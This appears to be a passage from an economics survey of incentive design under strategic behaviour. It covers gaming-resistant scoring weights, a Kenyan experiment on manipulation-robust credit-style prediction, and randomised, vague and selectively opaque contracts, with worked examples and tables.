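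The table's test for whether the principal can induce an activity compares an hour of that activity with the least time in which the agent could raise every feature by at least as much in other ways. If that time is less than an hour, no monotone rule can induce the activity, because an agent who switched would score no lower and could use the spare time to raise the score further. This also holds for complicated rules, so a principal gains nothing by replacing simple weights with a more elaborate formula.

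If the agent can't save time by switching, some set of fixed weights induces the activity. This part of the proof uses linear programming. Finding the quickest replacement for an hour of study is a cost-minimisation problem, and every such problem has a dual, a matching problem that puts prices on the features. In the example with 2.5 points for cheating, let p be the price of a test point and q the price of a homework point. The prices must make an hour of study worth exactly 1 and an hour of anything else worth no more than 1:

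2p + q = 1, 2.5p ≤ 1, 3q ≤ 1.

One solution is p = q = 1/3, which means equal weights. Another is p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, which gives the test two thirds of the weight. If cheating adds 4 points, the corresponding conditions have no solution.

The same reasoning applies to mixtures of activities. If the principal can induce one mixture, it can induce every other mixture of the same activities, though with different weights. As in the earlier examples, agents break ties in the principal's favour.

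Diminishing returns change which weights the teacher needs, but not whether suitable weights exist. In the original example without test cheating, suppose a student who spends all the available time studying is near the top of the test scale, where each hour adds only 1 test point instead of 2. If the test itself causes the slowdown, the teacher has to double the test's weight relative to homework, from 1/2 to 2/3 of the total.

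The result assumes the principal knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. Even then, finding the best mixture of effort it can induce is computationally hard in general, though manageable when the principal wants only a few activities. The agents in the model also use all their effort whatever the reward, so the rule affects only where the effort goes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass/fail decisions, in which agents want only a reasonably high chance of passing. It also allows for more general costs of effort and for agents who don't fully understand the rule.

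### Why the most predictive weights can be wrong

Suppose a teacher only wants to know how much students have learned. In earlier classes, where homework did not count and nobody copied, the best prediction of a student's knowledge gave the test a weight of 0.4 and homework 0.6. If the teacher adopts these weights, students copy and homework no longer reveals anything about what they know. If the teacher raises the test's weight to 1/2, students study and homework is informative again. But the best prediction from the new data will again give the test a weight of 0.4. The teacher has to keep the weight at 1/2 anyway, much as an inspector has to keep checking a workforce that looks honest.

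Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this problem for a designer who cares only about accuracy, when all manipulation is gaming. Each agent has a natural action η, which is what the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The designer observes x and makes a decision βx + β₀, such as a credit limit, and agents want this to be as high as possible. Gaming becomes more expensive the further agents move from their natural action, so they choose

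x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The more the decision depends on x, the more agents game it.

Gaming would do no harm if everyone had the same gaming ability, γ, because the designer could subtract the same amount from every x. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how to adjust a statistical model when future agents can manipulate the data at a known cost. In Frankel and Kartik's model, however, γ varies and the designer can't see it, so a high x may come from a creditworthy borrower or a skilled gamer.

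Suppose η and γ are independent, each with variance 1, and m = 1. If the designer sets β₀ so that decisions are right on average, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term arises because the decision responds too little to real differences between agents, and the second because it responds to gaming.

| Slope β the designer uses | Slope that best fits the resulting data | Average squared error |
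|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A naive designer estimates the slope from data that nobody has gamed and gets 1. Once agents respond, this rule is as inaccurate as one that ignores x. The designer can then re-estimate the slope each time agents respond. In this example the slope settles at 0.68, where the rule is the best possible for the data it generates.

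The designer can still do better by committing to a slope of 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best rule is always flatter than the one at which re-estimation settles (when that rule is unique and has a positive slope). Since 0.68 is already the best slope for the existing data, reducing it slightly does almost no harm. The reduction also discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative, and at first this gain is much larger than the loss. The designer should keep flattening the rule until the loss from flattening it further would equal the gain.

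This takes commitment because, when the principal uses a slope of 0.59, the slope that best fits the data is 0.74. Competition makes commitment even harder, because a single bank in a large market has little influence on how borrowers behave. If it used credit data less than its rivals did, it would only make worse decisions. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve accuracy in such a market.

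Their remedy, a flatter rule, works differently from the teacher's. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student has a fixed number of hours to spend, so multiplying all the weights by the same number has no effect. Frankel and Kartik's designer has a single measure and can choose only the overall strength of the rule. If agents could also respond with useful effort, a flatter rule would discourage that too.

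### When the designer controls only the score

Often one body calculates a score and another acts on it, as when a credit bureau scores borrowers and a lender decides on their loans. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* studies this arrangement. As Frankel and Kartik describe the model, people have a natural action and a gaming ability for each of several features, and an intermediary commits to a rule that combines the features into one score. The intermediary and the decision-maker both want accurate decisions, but the intermediary cannot control how the decision-maker uses the score.

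Shrinking a score based on a single feature would achieve nothing, because the lender could scale it back up. If the score uses two features, the lender can still rescale the total but cannot change how much each feature contributes relative to the other. To show the effect, we can keep the gameable measure from the last example and add a second one that nobody can game but that has a random error with variance 1.

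| | Weight on gameable measure | Weight on safe measure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both measures | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Lender can commit to its decisions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

A lender who sees both measures and can't commit gives the gameable one almost three times the weight of the safe one. The bureau's score cuts this ratio to less than two, so borrowers game less and the lender makes better decisions despite having less information. The score recovers about 70 percent of the benefit of full commitment.

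Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a designer with full commitment should respond less to every feature than one without it. This doesn't hold in the example, where the safe measure gains weight because nobody can game it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

These models don't show how much people game a rule in practice, or whether a designer can predict the gaming well enough to correct for it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, studied both questions in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. (The 2020 version was called *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.) Their app imitated the digital lenders that judge Kenyan borrowers by how they use their phones. Gaming was already a problem for such lenders. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

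Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people based on its estimate of a personal characteristic, such as income. In the income challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if their phone use resembled that of a high earner.

The researchers first measured what it cost people to change their behaviour. In some weeks participants had no reason to change, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one activity, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. If the cost of a change rises with its square, a payment of p per action changes behaviour by p/c actions, where c is the cost parameter. Dividing the payment by the change gives an estimate of c. The data broadly supported the assumption of a squared cost, although people responded less to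 penalties than to rewards.

The estimated cost parameter was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one US cent per action would therefore lead to about 29 more texts a week but only two more calls. Measures such as average call length were far harder to change. People also differed in gaming ability, as they do in Frankel and Kartik's model. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

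The researchers then compared two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule came from a standard statistical method (LASSO) and assumed behaviour would stay the same. The robust rule used the cost estimates to choose weights that would predict best after people responded. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added a little for incoming texts. The robust rule left the payment for calls almost unchanged, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

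Each week, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a characteristic, one of the two rules, and either secrecy or disclosure. All participants knew which characteristic the app was meant to guess, but only those assigned disclosure saw the payment formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. The researchers never gave a participant a hidden rule for a characteristic after disclosing one for it.

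When people could see the rule, about three quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the characteristics were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39 percent when they could not. People who had to guess how high earners use their phones tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the estimates for this challenge are imprecise.

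The next table gives the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error), pooled over all characteristics. The average payout was $3.96 under the ordinary rule and $3.54 under the robust one.

| | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3 percent above that of the hidden ordinary rule, so designing the rule to anticipate gaming removed 59 percent of the increase. The standard error of that last estimate is almost 19 percentage points, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. Disclosure raised the robust rule's error by 11 percent compared with its own hidden version. When hidden, the two rules performed about equally well, so preparing for gaming did little harm even if no gaming occurred.

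The price of opacity was negative for both rules, meaning that each predicted better when it was hidden. The comparison favours secrecy more than a real market would, because participants had a week to guess each hidden rule and no way to look it up, whereas the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards took months.

The cost estimates predicted the robust rule's performance much better than the ordinary rule's. When the rules were disclosed, the estimates implied an error of $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the ordinary rule, whose actual error was $4.64. People evidently did less damage to the ordinary rule than the model predicted. A designer could use such estimates to choose a safer rule, but they are not a reliable forecast of how badly an unsafe one will fail.

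Lenders usually respond to gaming by retraining their models on new data. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how gaming can cause harm, retraining never converged. The rule alternated between high and low weights on the easiest behaviour to manipulate, and its average squared error stayed above 1,000 in the rounds they report, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

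### How far the Kenyan results carry

The choice of characteristics probably exaggerated the effects. In their 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues say they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. With randomly chosen characteristics, both the harm from disclosure and the benefit of the robust rule might be smaller.

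The predictions were also weak even when the rule was hidden. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income and in scores on a reasoning test, so for these characteristics a hidden rule was only slightly more accurate than paying everyone the same. A lender with better data could lose more accuracy by disclosing its rule.

Measuring the costs of gaming requires months of paid experiments, which many organisations could not run. In the 2020 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues report a cheaper alternative. They asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions implied costs that were too low on average, but these had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. This suggests that surveys can help a designer identify which measures are easy to game.

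The experiment measured only gaming, since sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer. The 2020 version says its model does not cover students who learn more by studying for a test. Publishing a rule that rewards useful effort might make the rule less accurate and still leave the principal better off. The Kenyan data cannot show how often that happens.

People may also learn to respond to a rule without seeing its formula. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulated people who asked the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 how to divide their effort among the features in a scoring algorithm. The models did not have the exact formula. In most of the five settings, their advice raised scores by as much as a standard theoretical model of strategic behaviour, though they sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. The simulation can't show how many people would follow such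 advice, but it suggests that hiding the exact weights offers limited protection when people can tell which features matter.

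## Can uncertainty about weights or payments improve effort?

Hiding the weights in a rule protects the principal only while agents cannot guess them, and setting the weights at random prevents agents from guessing them. Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument about civil service examinations in 1830, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. Candidates who didn't know what the test would cover would have to study the whole subject, which would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

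Experience with published scores has since strengthened the argument. U.S. News ranked American law schools by a formula that gave 40 percent of the weight to reputation, 25 percent to selectivity, 20 percent to graduates' job placement and 15 percent to faculty resources. Some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates. England's National Health Service scored hospitals on published lists of indicators, and in 2004 Bevan and Hood proposed making the assessment more random, like an exam with unseen questions.

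Random pay is more expensive when agents are risk-averse, but it can still be worthwhile if they reduce their risk by working in the way the principal wants.

### A hidden preference between two tasks

Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks, such as a doctor who should see patients quickly and also treat them carefully. The principal measures the result of each task with a random error of variance σ². One task is easier for the agent, but the principal doesn't know which. If it is task 1, efforts of e₁ and e₂ cost the agent

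½(e₁ + λe₂)²,

where λ is greater than 1, so a unit of effort on task 2 costs as much as λ units on task 1. If task 2 is easier, the cost is ½(λe₁ + e₂)². The two cases are equally likely. An agent who receives pay w has utility

−exp(−r(w − cost)),

where a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. The principal's benefit, before it pays the agent, is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort)/(δ + 1),

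where δ is at least 1. If δ is 4, extra effort on the neglected task is worth four times as much as extra effort on the other. Pay is linear, meaning a fixed amount plus a constant bonus per unit of each measured result.

Suppose λ is 1.2. If the principal pays 10 per unit for both tasks, the agent works only on the easier one. To get work on both, the principal must raise the payment for the harder task to 12 per unit. The agent is then indifferent to how it divides its effort and, by convention, chooses the division the principal prefers.

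A principal who doesn't know which task is harder could offer a choice of two contracts, one paying 12 for task 1 and 10 for task 2, and the other the reverse. But an agent who finds task 1 easier will choose the first contract and do only task 1.

Making one of the contracts more generous doesn't solve this. Call the agents 1 and 2 after their easier tasks, let C₁ and C₂ be the contracts meant for them, and write V₁(C₂) for what C₂ is worth to agent 1. Since C₁ pays more for task 2, it is worth more to agent 2 than to agent 1. Likewise, C₂ is worth more to agent 1. If each agent chose the intended contract, we would have

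V₁(C₁) ≥ V₁(C₂) > V₂(C₂) ≥ V₂(C₁) > V₁(C₁),

which is impossible because V₁(C₁) cannot exceed itself. So no published menu of linear contracts gets both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. The best one either lets both kinds do only their easier task, or gets one kind to do both tasks and leaves the other with a rent for doing only the easier one.

### A coin toss between two formulas

The principal can do better by committing to toss a coin after the agent has worked. In the simplest version, the coin decides which of two tasks earns a bonus of β per unit, and the other earns nothing. The agent knows the odds but not the outcome.

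An agent who neglects the harder task will be poorly paid if the coin selects it. A risk-averse agent can insure against this by working on both. To see how much, let m_easy be the value to the agent of an extra euro when the coin picks the easier task, and m_hard its value when the coin picks the harder one. An extra unit of effort on the easier task is worth ½βm_easy, and an extra unit on the harder task is worth ½βm_hard but costs λ times as much. An agent who works on both tasks must therefore have

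m_hard/m_easy = λ.

With the utility function above, the value of an extra euro falls exponentially as pay rises. The toss changes the agent's average pay by β(e_easy − e_hard), so the condition becomes

exp(rβ(e_easy − e_hard)) = λ,

or e_easy − e_hard = ln λ/(rβ). The efforts are more equal when the agent dislikes risk more, when the bonus is larger and when the tasks are closer in difficulty.

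The principal can also pay a bonus of kβ for the task the coin doesn't pick, with k between −1 and 1. The balancing condition is then

exp(rβ(1 − k)(e_easy − e_hard)) = (λ − k)/(1 − λk).

A lower k makes the toss matter more, which brings the two efforts closer together. If k is 1/λ or higher, the agent does only the easier task.

In this example, money is in thousands of euros, λ = 1.2, δ = 4 and r = 4. With this value of r, the agent would pay about €19 to avoid a fair bet of €100. The measurement errors are independent and have a variance of 0.02. If the principal sets β = 0.8 and k = 0, the difference in effort is 0.182/3.2 = 0.057. The agent's other condition, e_easy + λe_hard = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ), then gives e_easy = 0.196 and e_hard = 0.139.

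These efforts are worth €151 to the principal. It must compensate the agent for €66 of effort, €26 of risk from measurement errors and only €1 of risk from the coin toss, because the agent has insured against most of that risk. The principal keeps €58, whereas it would keep €38 with the best published menu. Fine-tuning β and k would raise the €58 by less than €1.

The next table applies Ederer and colleagues' formulas to other values of λ. The last column shows what the principal would earn if it knew which task was easier.

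| Relative cost of the harder task (λ) | Best published menu | Best coin toss | Principal knows the easier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | €55 | €108 | €108 |
| 1.2 | €38 | €58 | €86 |
| 1.5 | €25 | €27 | €63 |
| 2 | €19 | under €3 | €40 |

If λ is exactly 1, a published contract with equal bonuses also earns the principal €108, as long as an indifferent agent divides the effort evenly. If the agent has even a very slight hidden preference between the tasks, the best published menu earns only about half as much, while the coin toss loses almost nothing. But when the harder task costs the agent twice as much, the agent will work on it only if exposed to so much risk that the principal does better to accept specialisation.

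### When the coin toss is worth its cost

Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract beats any coin toss of this kind in three situations:

- The agent has no private information. A principal that knows which task is harder can pay λ times as much for it. If the tasks are equally hard, equal bonuses are enough.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. With a bonus of 0.8 in the example, this happens when r is below about 0.63, which describes someone who would give up no more than €3 to avoid the €100 bet.
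- Balanced effort isn't valuable enough. If δ is no greater than λ, the extra value of work on the harder task doesn't cover its extra cost.

In each situation, a published contract can induce the same total effort, as measured by its cost, with less risk for the agent.

They also identify three limiting cases in which the coin toss beats every published menu, provided δ is high enough. In one, the top row of the table, the agent's preference is very weak. In another, the agent is extremely averse to risk, but measurement errors are small enough to impose only a moderate cost. This agent insures almost completely against the coin toss, so the efforts are nearly equal.

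In the remaining case, the errors are negligible or almost perfectly correlated. Rewarding both results normally helps because independent errors partly cancel out. When there is nothing to gain from this averaging, the principal can set k close to −1, rewarding one result and penalising the other at nearly the same rate. The agent then makes the two efforts almost equal to avoid a large loss. In all three limits, the principal earns almost as much as if it knew which task was easier.

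The principal doesn't always need to commit to the odds. If it chooses the formula while the agent is working, it is willing to choose at random, because both kinds of agent are equally common and it therefore expects equal results on the two tasks on average. It can also wait until it sees the results and then pick the cheaper formula. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues found that waiting earns the principal at least as much as the coin toss, because agents expect it to reward whichever task they have neglected. In the inspection game, by contrast, the principal lost money whenever it could not commit to a checking rate.

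Ederer and colleagues extend the model to jobs with many tasks, where the principal rewards a random few, much like Bentham's examination. Suppose a student finds one of ten topics 1.5 times as hard as the others. If the exam rewards seven or more topics, the student won't study the hard one, but if it rewards fewer, a sufficiently cautious student may study all ten. Random selection can help here even if testing everything would cost nothing, whereas Lazear's argument for secret exam questions relied on a limit to how much the exam could test.

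The mechanism depends on results that vary in size. In a model by MacDonald and Marx, each task either succeeds or fails, and more effort makes success more likely but not larger. Ederer and colleagues point out that a coin toss would not encourage balanced effort in this model, because effort on one task doesn't change how much the agent needs the bonus from the other.

### What linear pay leaves open

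The comparison so far covers only linear contracts. If the principal can publish any formula, it never needs the coin. For each pair of results, it can instead pay the certain amount that the agent would value as much as the toss. The agent's incentives on both tasks stay the same, and because the agent is risk-averse, the principal pays less on average.

In the example, with β = 0.8 and k = 0, the certain payment is

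α − ¼ ln(½exp(−3.2x₁) + ½exp(−3.2x₂)),

where α is the fixed amount and x₁ and x₂ are the measured results. This is the average of the two possible payments minus a penalty that grows as the results move apart. It would save the principal about €13 and raise its payoff from €58 to €71.

The analysis shows that randomness can beat simple published contracts, but not that it beats all published contracts. Ederer and colleagues defend the restriction to simple contracts by arguing that complex formulas are hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complicated incentives chose efforts further from the ones that would have paid them most. That is a good reason to avoid the formula above. But a principal could also announce a rough penalty for unequal results, and the theory doesn't establish whether people would respond to that less reliably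 than to a coin toss.

### A set of possible contracts

The coin toss requires agents to know the odds, but *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies agents who don't. Contracts often contain vague terms, such as one requiring a builder to use "superior materials". Economists usually explain such terms by the difficulty of writing precise ones, but a principal might also choose them deliberately.

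In the model, the principal announces a set of payment rules without saying how likely each one is to apply. The agent assumes each action will be paid under whichever rule pays least for it on average, and chooses the action that is best under that assumption. Both sides are otherwise risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

The following example uses their numbers, multiplied by 100, for a salesperson preparing to visit a customer. Any sale is worth €200 to the principal.

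| Preparation | Cost to the salesperson | Chance of selling a printer | Chance of selling a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0 | 0 |
| Printers only | €25 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Scanners only | €25 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | €75 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A salesperson who prepares for both products always sells exactly one. With a published commission of t per sale, preparing for both yields t − 75 and preparing for one yields t/2 − 25, so the commission must be at least €100 to make preparing for both worthwhile. At €100, the principal keeps €100 and the salesperson earns a rent of €25.

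Now suppose the principal announces that one product carries a commission of €150 and the other carries none, but doesn't reveal which. A salesperson who prepares only for printers fears that the commission is on scanners, and expects to lose €25 if it is. Preparing for both products earns an average of €75 whichever one carries the commission, just enough to cover the cost of preparing. The salesperson therefore prepares for both, and the principal keeps €125.

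This works only if the salesperson believes that either rule might apply. If the principal offered €150 for printers or €200 for scanners, it would prefer the printer rule, and the salesperson would expect that rule to apply. Dütting and colleagues therefore require every rule in the set to cost the principal the same when the agent takes the action the principal wants. This requirement doesn't limit what the principal can earn, because the principal can scale down a more expensive rule until the costs match, and the agent will still choose the same action.

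In the model, the principal chooses the rule before seeing the sale. If it could choose afterward, it would always pay commission on the product the customer didn't buy, even though the rules have equal average costs.

In the sales example, the principal gains only what the salesperson loses. But vagueness can benefit both sides when it lets the principal get a more productive action for less pay. In another example, the best published contract induces a low-effort action that gives the principal 3 and the agent 0. Inducing a more productive action with a published contract would require so much extra pay that the principal would earn only 2.4. A vague contract induces the productive action and gives the principal 4 and the agent 0.2.

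### How much vagueness can gain

If no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal, a vague contract can earn the principal at most n − 1 times as much as the best published one, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from. This is because a published linear contract can always earn the principal at least 1/(n − 1) of the largest possible surplus, and no contract can earn the principal more than the whole surplus. Some cases come arbitrarily close to this limit, but in the sales example the limit is 3 and the actual ratio is 1.25. With two actions the limit is 1, so in the basic model, where the agent either works or shirks, a vague contract cannot earn more than the best published one.

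There is no limit if some results harm the principal. Suppose a project either succeeds, which earns the principal 250, or fails in one of two ways, either of which costs the principal 250. Working carefully costs the agent 20 and leads to success with probability 0.6 and to each kind of failure with probability 0.2. The agent also has two careless methods, each of which costs 10, succeeds half the time, and can fail in only one way.

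A published contract has to pay the agent 100 after a success, or 60 on average, to induce careful work. That work is worth only 50 to the principal, who does better to drop the project and earn 0. A vague contract pays 100 after one of the two kinds of failure, without saying which, and nothing otherwise. Each careless method might then earn the agent nothing, while careful work earns 20 on average whichever failure is rewarded. The principal makes 30 from the vague contract.

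Few principals would reward failure, so this example is of more mathematical than practical interest. If better results must always pay at least as much as worse ones, the best vague contract consists of bonuses for reaching unspecified thresholds. Dütting and colleagues compare this to an assistant professor not knowing exactly how much research a promotion requires. In one of their examples with this restriction, vagueness raises the principal's payoff only from 21.4 to 21.5.

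Vagueness about the general level of pay does not help the principal. If a firm says only that its commission will be between 5 and 10 percent, a pessimistic salesperson acts as if it were 5 percent, so the firm would get the same effort by publishing that figure. Dütting and colleagues prove that vagueness can help only if the principal is allowed to use pay rules that cross, meaning that one pays more after some results and the other pays more after others. The two formulas in the coin toss also cross. An agent who knew the relative pay of the tasks but not the overall level would have no reason to divide effort more evenly.

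### Agents who toss their own coin

Instead of preparing for both products, the salesperson can toss a coin and prepare for printers after heads and scanners after tails. Whichever product pays commission, this gives a 1/4 chance of earning €150, or €37.50 on average, for a cost of €25. The expected profit of €12.50 is higher than the profit from preparing for both. To prevent this, the principal has to raise average pay to €100, the same as under the published contract.

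Dütting and colleagues prove that once agents can randomise, every vague contract has a published counterpart that gives both sides the same payoffs. The proof uses a game in which the agent chooses a mixture of actions and an opponent tries to keep the agent's payoff low. The opponent can use any payment rule that costs the principal the same for the action the principal wants. By the min-max theorem, one of these rules keeps the agent's payoff as low as the opponent could by choosing among all of them, so the principal can publish that rule instead of the vague contract.

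The argument goes back to 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg claimed that people tend to prefer bets with known odds, and Howard Raiffa replied that they could turn unknown odds into known ones by mentally tossing a coin. Economists still disagree about whether this works. Once the salesperson's coin has landed on heads, preparing for printers could again lose €25 in the worst case, so a pessimist may not do it. If agents foresee that they won't follow the coin, or never think of tossing one, vague contracts keep their advantage.

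### What the mechanisms assume about people

For the principal's coin toss to improve effort, the agent must dislike risk and know the odds, but doesn't have to be pessimistic. Such an agent wouldn't gain from privately tossing a coin to choose between two levels of effort, because the random choice is never better than the better of the two. The principal has to compensate the agent for the added risk, and gains only if the improvement in effort is worth more than that compensation.

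Vague contracts create no such cost in the model, and they don't rely on deceiving the agent about pay, since a salesperson who prepares for both products earns €75 on average under either rule. Pessimism matters because it makes the alternatives to preparing for both look bad. A risk-neutral salesperson who thought the two rules equally likely would expect an average commission of €75 per sale and prepare for only one product. If each product were in fact equally likely to carry the commission, the principal would earn €62.50 on average, compared with the €100 it could get by publishing the rule. A principal that misjudges how its agents think can therefore lose more from vagueness than it hoped to gain.

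González-Jiménez (2024) studies another reason for a principal to add risk to pay. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to medium and large ones, so a lottery-like contract with a small chance of a large prize may motivate them more than a guaranteed payment equal to its average value.

### Experiments with uncertain pay

Experiments have mostly tested simpler kinds of uncertainty. Johnson and Cooper offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, contracts that varied in how clearly they explained the link between pay and performance. Ambiguity changed how willing people were to accept the work and how likely they were to quit before finishing, but not how well they performed. Its effects did not always grow as ambiguity increased.

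*Ambiguity in performance pay* (2026), a closely related experiment, found that ambiguous incentives had negative effects on several measures. Clear piece rates improved performance compared with fixed pay, mainly because of who accepted the contract, but ambiguous incentives did not. A principal that makes its pay vague may therefore fail to attract the better workers that clear piece rates drew to Lazear's auto-glass company. The models of Ederer and colleagues and Dütting and colleagues omit this effect because they take the pool of agents as given.

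Intermittent pay may, however, keep people working longer. Hogarth and Villeval (2015), in *Ambiguous incentives and the persistence of effort*, let participants in a real-effort experiment decide when to quit. Some were paid continuously and others intermittently, in either a fixed or a random pattern. The experimenters stopped all payments after a number of periods that participants didn't know in advance. Those paid continuously quit as soon as the payments stopped, while those paid intermittently continued for longer. Less able and more risk-averse participants quit sooner.

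A likely explanation is that people used to gaps in their pay could not tell that the payments had ended. If so, the extra effort comes from a mistaken belief about the rule, and a principal could get unpaid work this way only until people noticed. The coin toss and the vague contract do not depend on such a mistake.

None of these three experiments tests whether uncertainty makes people divide their effort more evenly, which is how it benefits the principal in both models. Vague contracts also require pessimism, and *Ambiguous Sticks and Carrots* provides evidence on this by comparing bonuses with economically equivalent penalties. Previous research suggested that people work harder to avoid a penalty than to earn a bonus. When the experimenters made the payoffs more ambiguous, effort fell under penalty contracts, while bonus contracts showed a contrasting effect. The researchers had predicted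 this pattern because they thought ambiguity leaves room for optimism. In the earlier example, an optimistic salesperson would assume that printers carried the €150 commission and prepare only for them.

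## Can a truthful but vague description raise the principal's payoff?

The vague contracts of Dütting and colleagues work only on pessimistic agents. But when agents differ, a principal can also gain from being vague with agents who expect the average and, as a group, receive it. Haupt and Hitzig study a principal that knows something about each agent that affects the value of the agent's effort or the cost of paying for it. The principal sorts the agents into groups, and whatever it tells a group must be true of the group as a whole.

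Suppose a worker with characteristic s, such as the division they work in, belongs to group k and produces result q. The communicated contract, ĝₖ(q), is what the principal tells the whole group, namely the possible payments after that result and the share of workers who will get each one. The realised contract, gₖ(q, s), is what the principal actually pays this worker. The two are consistent if, for every result q and payment x,

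Σₛ (share of group k with characteristic s) × Pr[gₖ(q, s) = x] = Pr[ĝₖ(q) = x].

The contract is transparent if workers with different characteristics are in different groups, because each worker then hears their own payment.

### One announcement for two divisions

In Haupt and Hitzig's main example, a firm has two divisions of equal size and earns 1 whenever an employee meets a target. Because of taxes and administrative costs, a bonus of x costs the firm x in one division but only x/4 in the other. Employees value a bonus at its square root, and effort a costs them ½a². They therefore choose an effort equal to the average square root of the bonuses they think they might get. (Haupt and Hitzig call a the probability of meeting the target, but it exceeds 1 in one case, so it is better to read it as the average number of targets met.)

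The firm can announce a separate bonus to each division, and the best bonuses are then 1/3 and 4/3. Or it can tell everyone that half of them will get 1/4 and half will get 2, and then pay the 2 in the cheap division. The last column shows the best bonuses for a single announcement, 2/15 and 32/15.

| | Separate announcements | "Half get 1/4, half get 2" | Best single announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
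| Bonus in the costly division | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Bonus in the cheap division | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Effort in the costly division | 0.577 | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| Effort in the cheap division | 1.155 | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| Firm's payoff per employee | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.609 |
| Surplus in the costly division | 0.167 | 0.021 | −0.083 |
| Surplus in the cheap division | 0.667 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Average surplus | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.417 |

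Surplus is the employee's utility from bonuses minus the cost of effort. The firm's payoff from separate announcements is 1/√3 (about 0.577), although Haupt and Hitzig print it as 0.55.

The firm gains because the promise of a large bonus motivates both divisions, but the firm pays it only where it is cheap. With the best single announcement, the firm keeps two thirds of the value of each target, the same share as with separate announcements. Its whole gain comes from the rise in average effort from 0.866 to 0.913.

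This makes the costly division worse off, because its employees work much harder than they would if they knew their bonus, and then receive less. Under the best single announcement, they would have been better off refusing the contract, which Haupt and Hitzig acknowledge can happen. The cheap division's gain exactly offsets the costly division's loss. Average surplus rises in the middle column only because the bonuses there are a little more generous than the firm's best choice.

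This promise is easier to keep than a promise to carry out checks. Once the employees have done the work, the firm still owes large bonuses to half of those who meet their targets. Its original plan is still the cheapest way to pay them, so it has no reason to change who gets what. Anyone who can see how many bonuses of each size the firm paid can check that it kept its promise.

### Which agents should hear the same thing?

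The firm could also regroup its employees, for instance by moving some of the cheap division into a mixed group. To compare all the possibilities, let α be the share of a group that comes from the costly division, and let V(α) be the firm's best payoff per employee when it makes one announcement to that group. In the example,

V(α) = 0.385 × √(4 − 3α).

This gives 0.770 for a group from the cheap division, 0.385 for a group from the costly one and 0.609 for an even mixture. Separate announcements earn the average of the first two, 0.577, which is the midpoint of the line joining the ends of the curve. Haupt and Hitzig prove that the firm's highest payoff across all groupings is the height of the concave envelope of V, the same construction that gave the best pattern of patrols.

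Here V is concave, so its concave envelope is V itself, and the firm does best by making the same announcement to everyone. Putting half of the cheap division in its own group and everyone else in a mixed group would lower the firm's payoff from 0.609 to 0.601.

If V is convex, the envelope is the straight line and full transparency is best. This happens when paying each agent costs the same but their effort differs in value. Suppose a bonus of x costs the firm x in both divisions, but meeting a target is worth 1 in the first division and 2 in the second. With separate bonuses of 1/3 and 2/3, the firm earns 0.737. With a single announcement, the most it can earn is 0.707, by paying everyone 1/2. The firm wants more effort where targets are worth more, but a single announcement gives everyone the same incentive. The firm also can't save money by directing the large bonuses to a cheaper division,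 because bonuses cost the same in both.

### Why risk aversion matters

A vague announcement makes pay uncertain, and risk-averse employees work less for uncertain pay than for the same average amount paid with certainty. In the main example, where employees value money at its square root, opacity raises the firm's payoff only from 0.577 to 0.609. If they valued money at face value, the firm would announce that half of them will get nothing and half will get 4, and its payoff would rise from 0.625 to 1.

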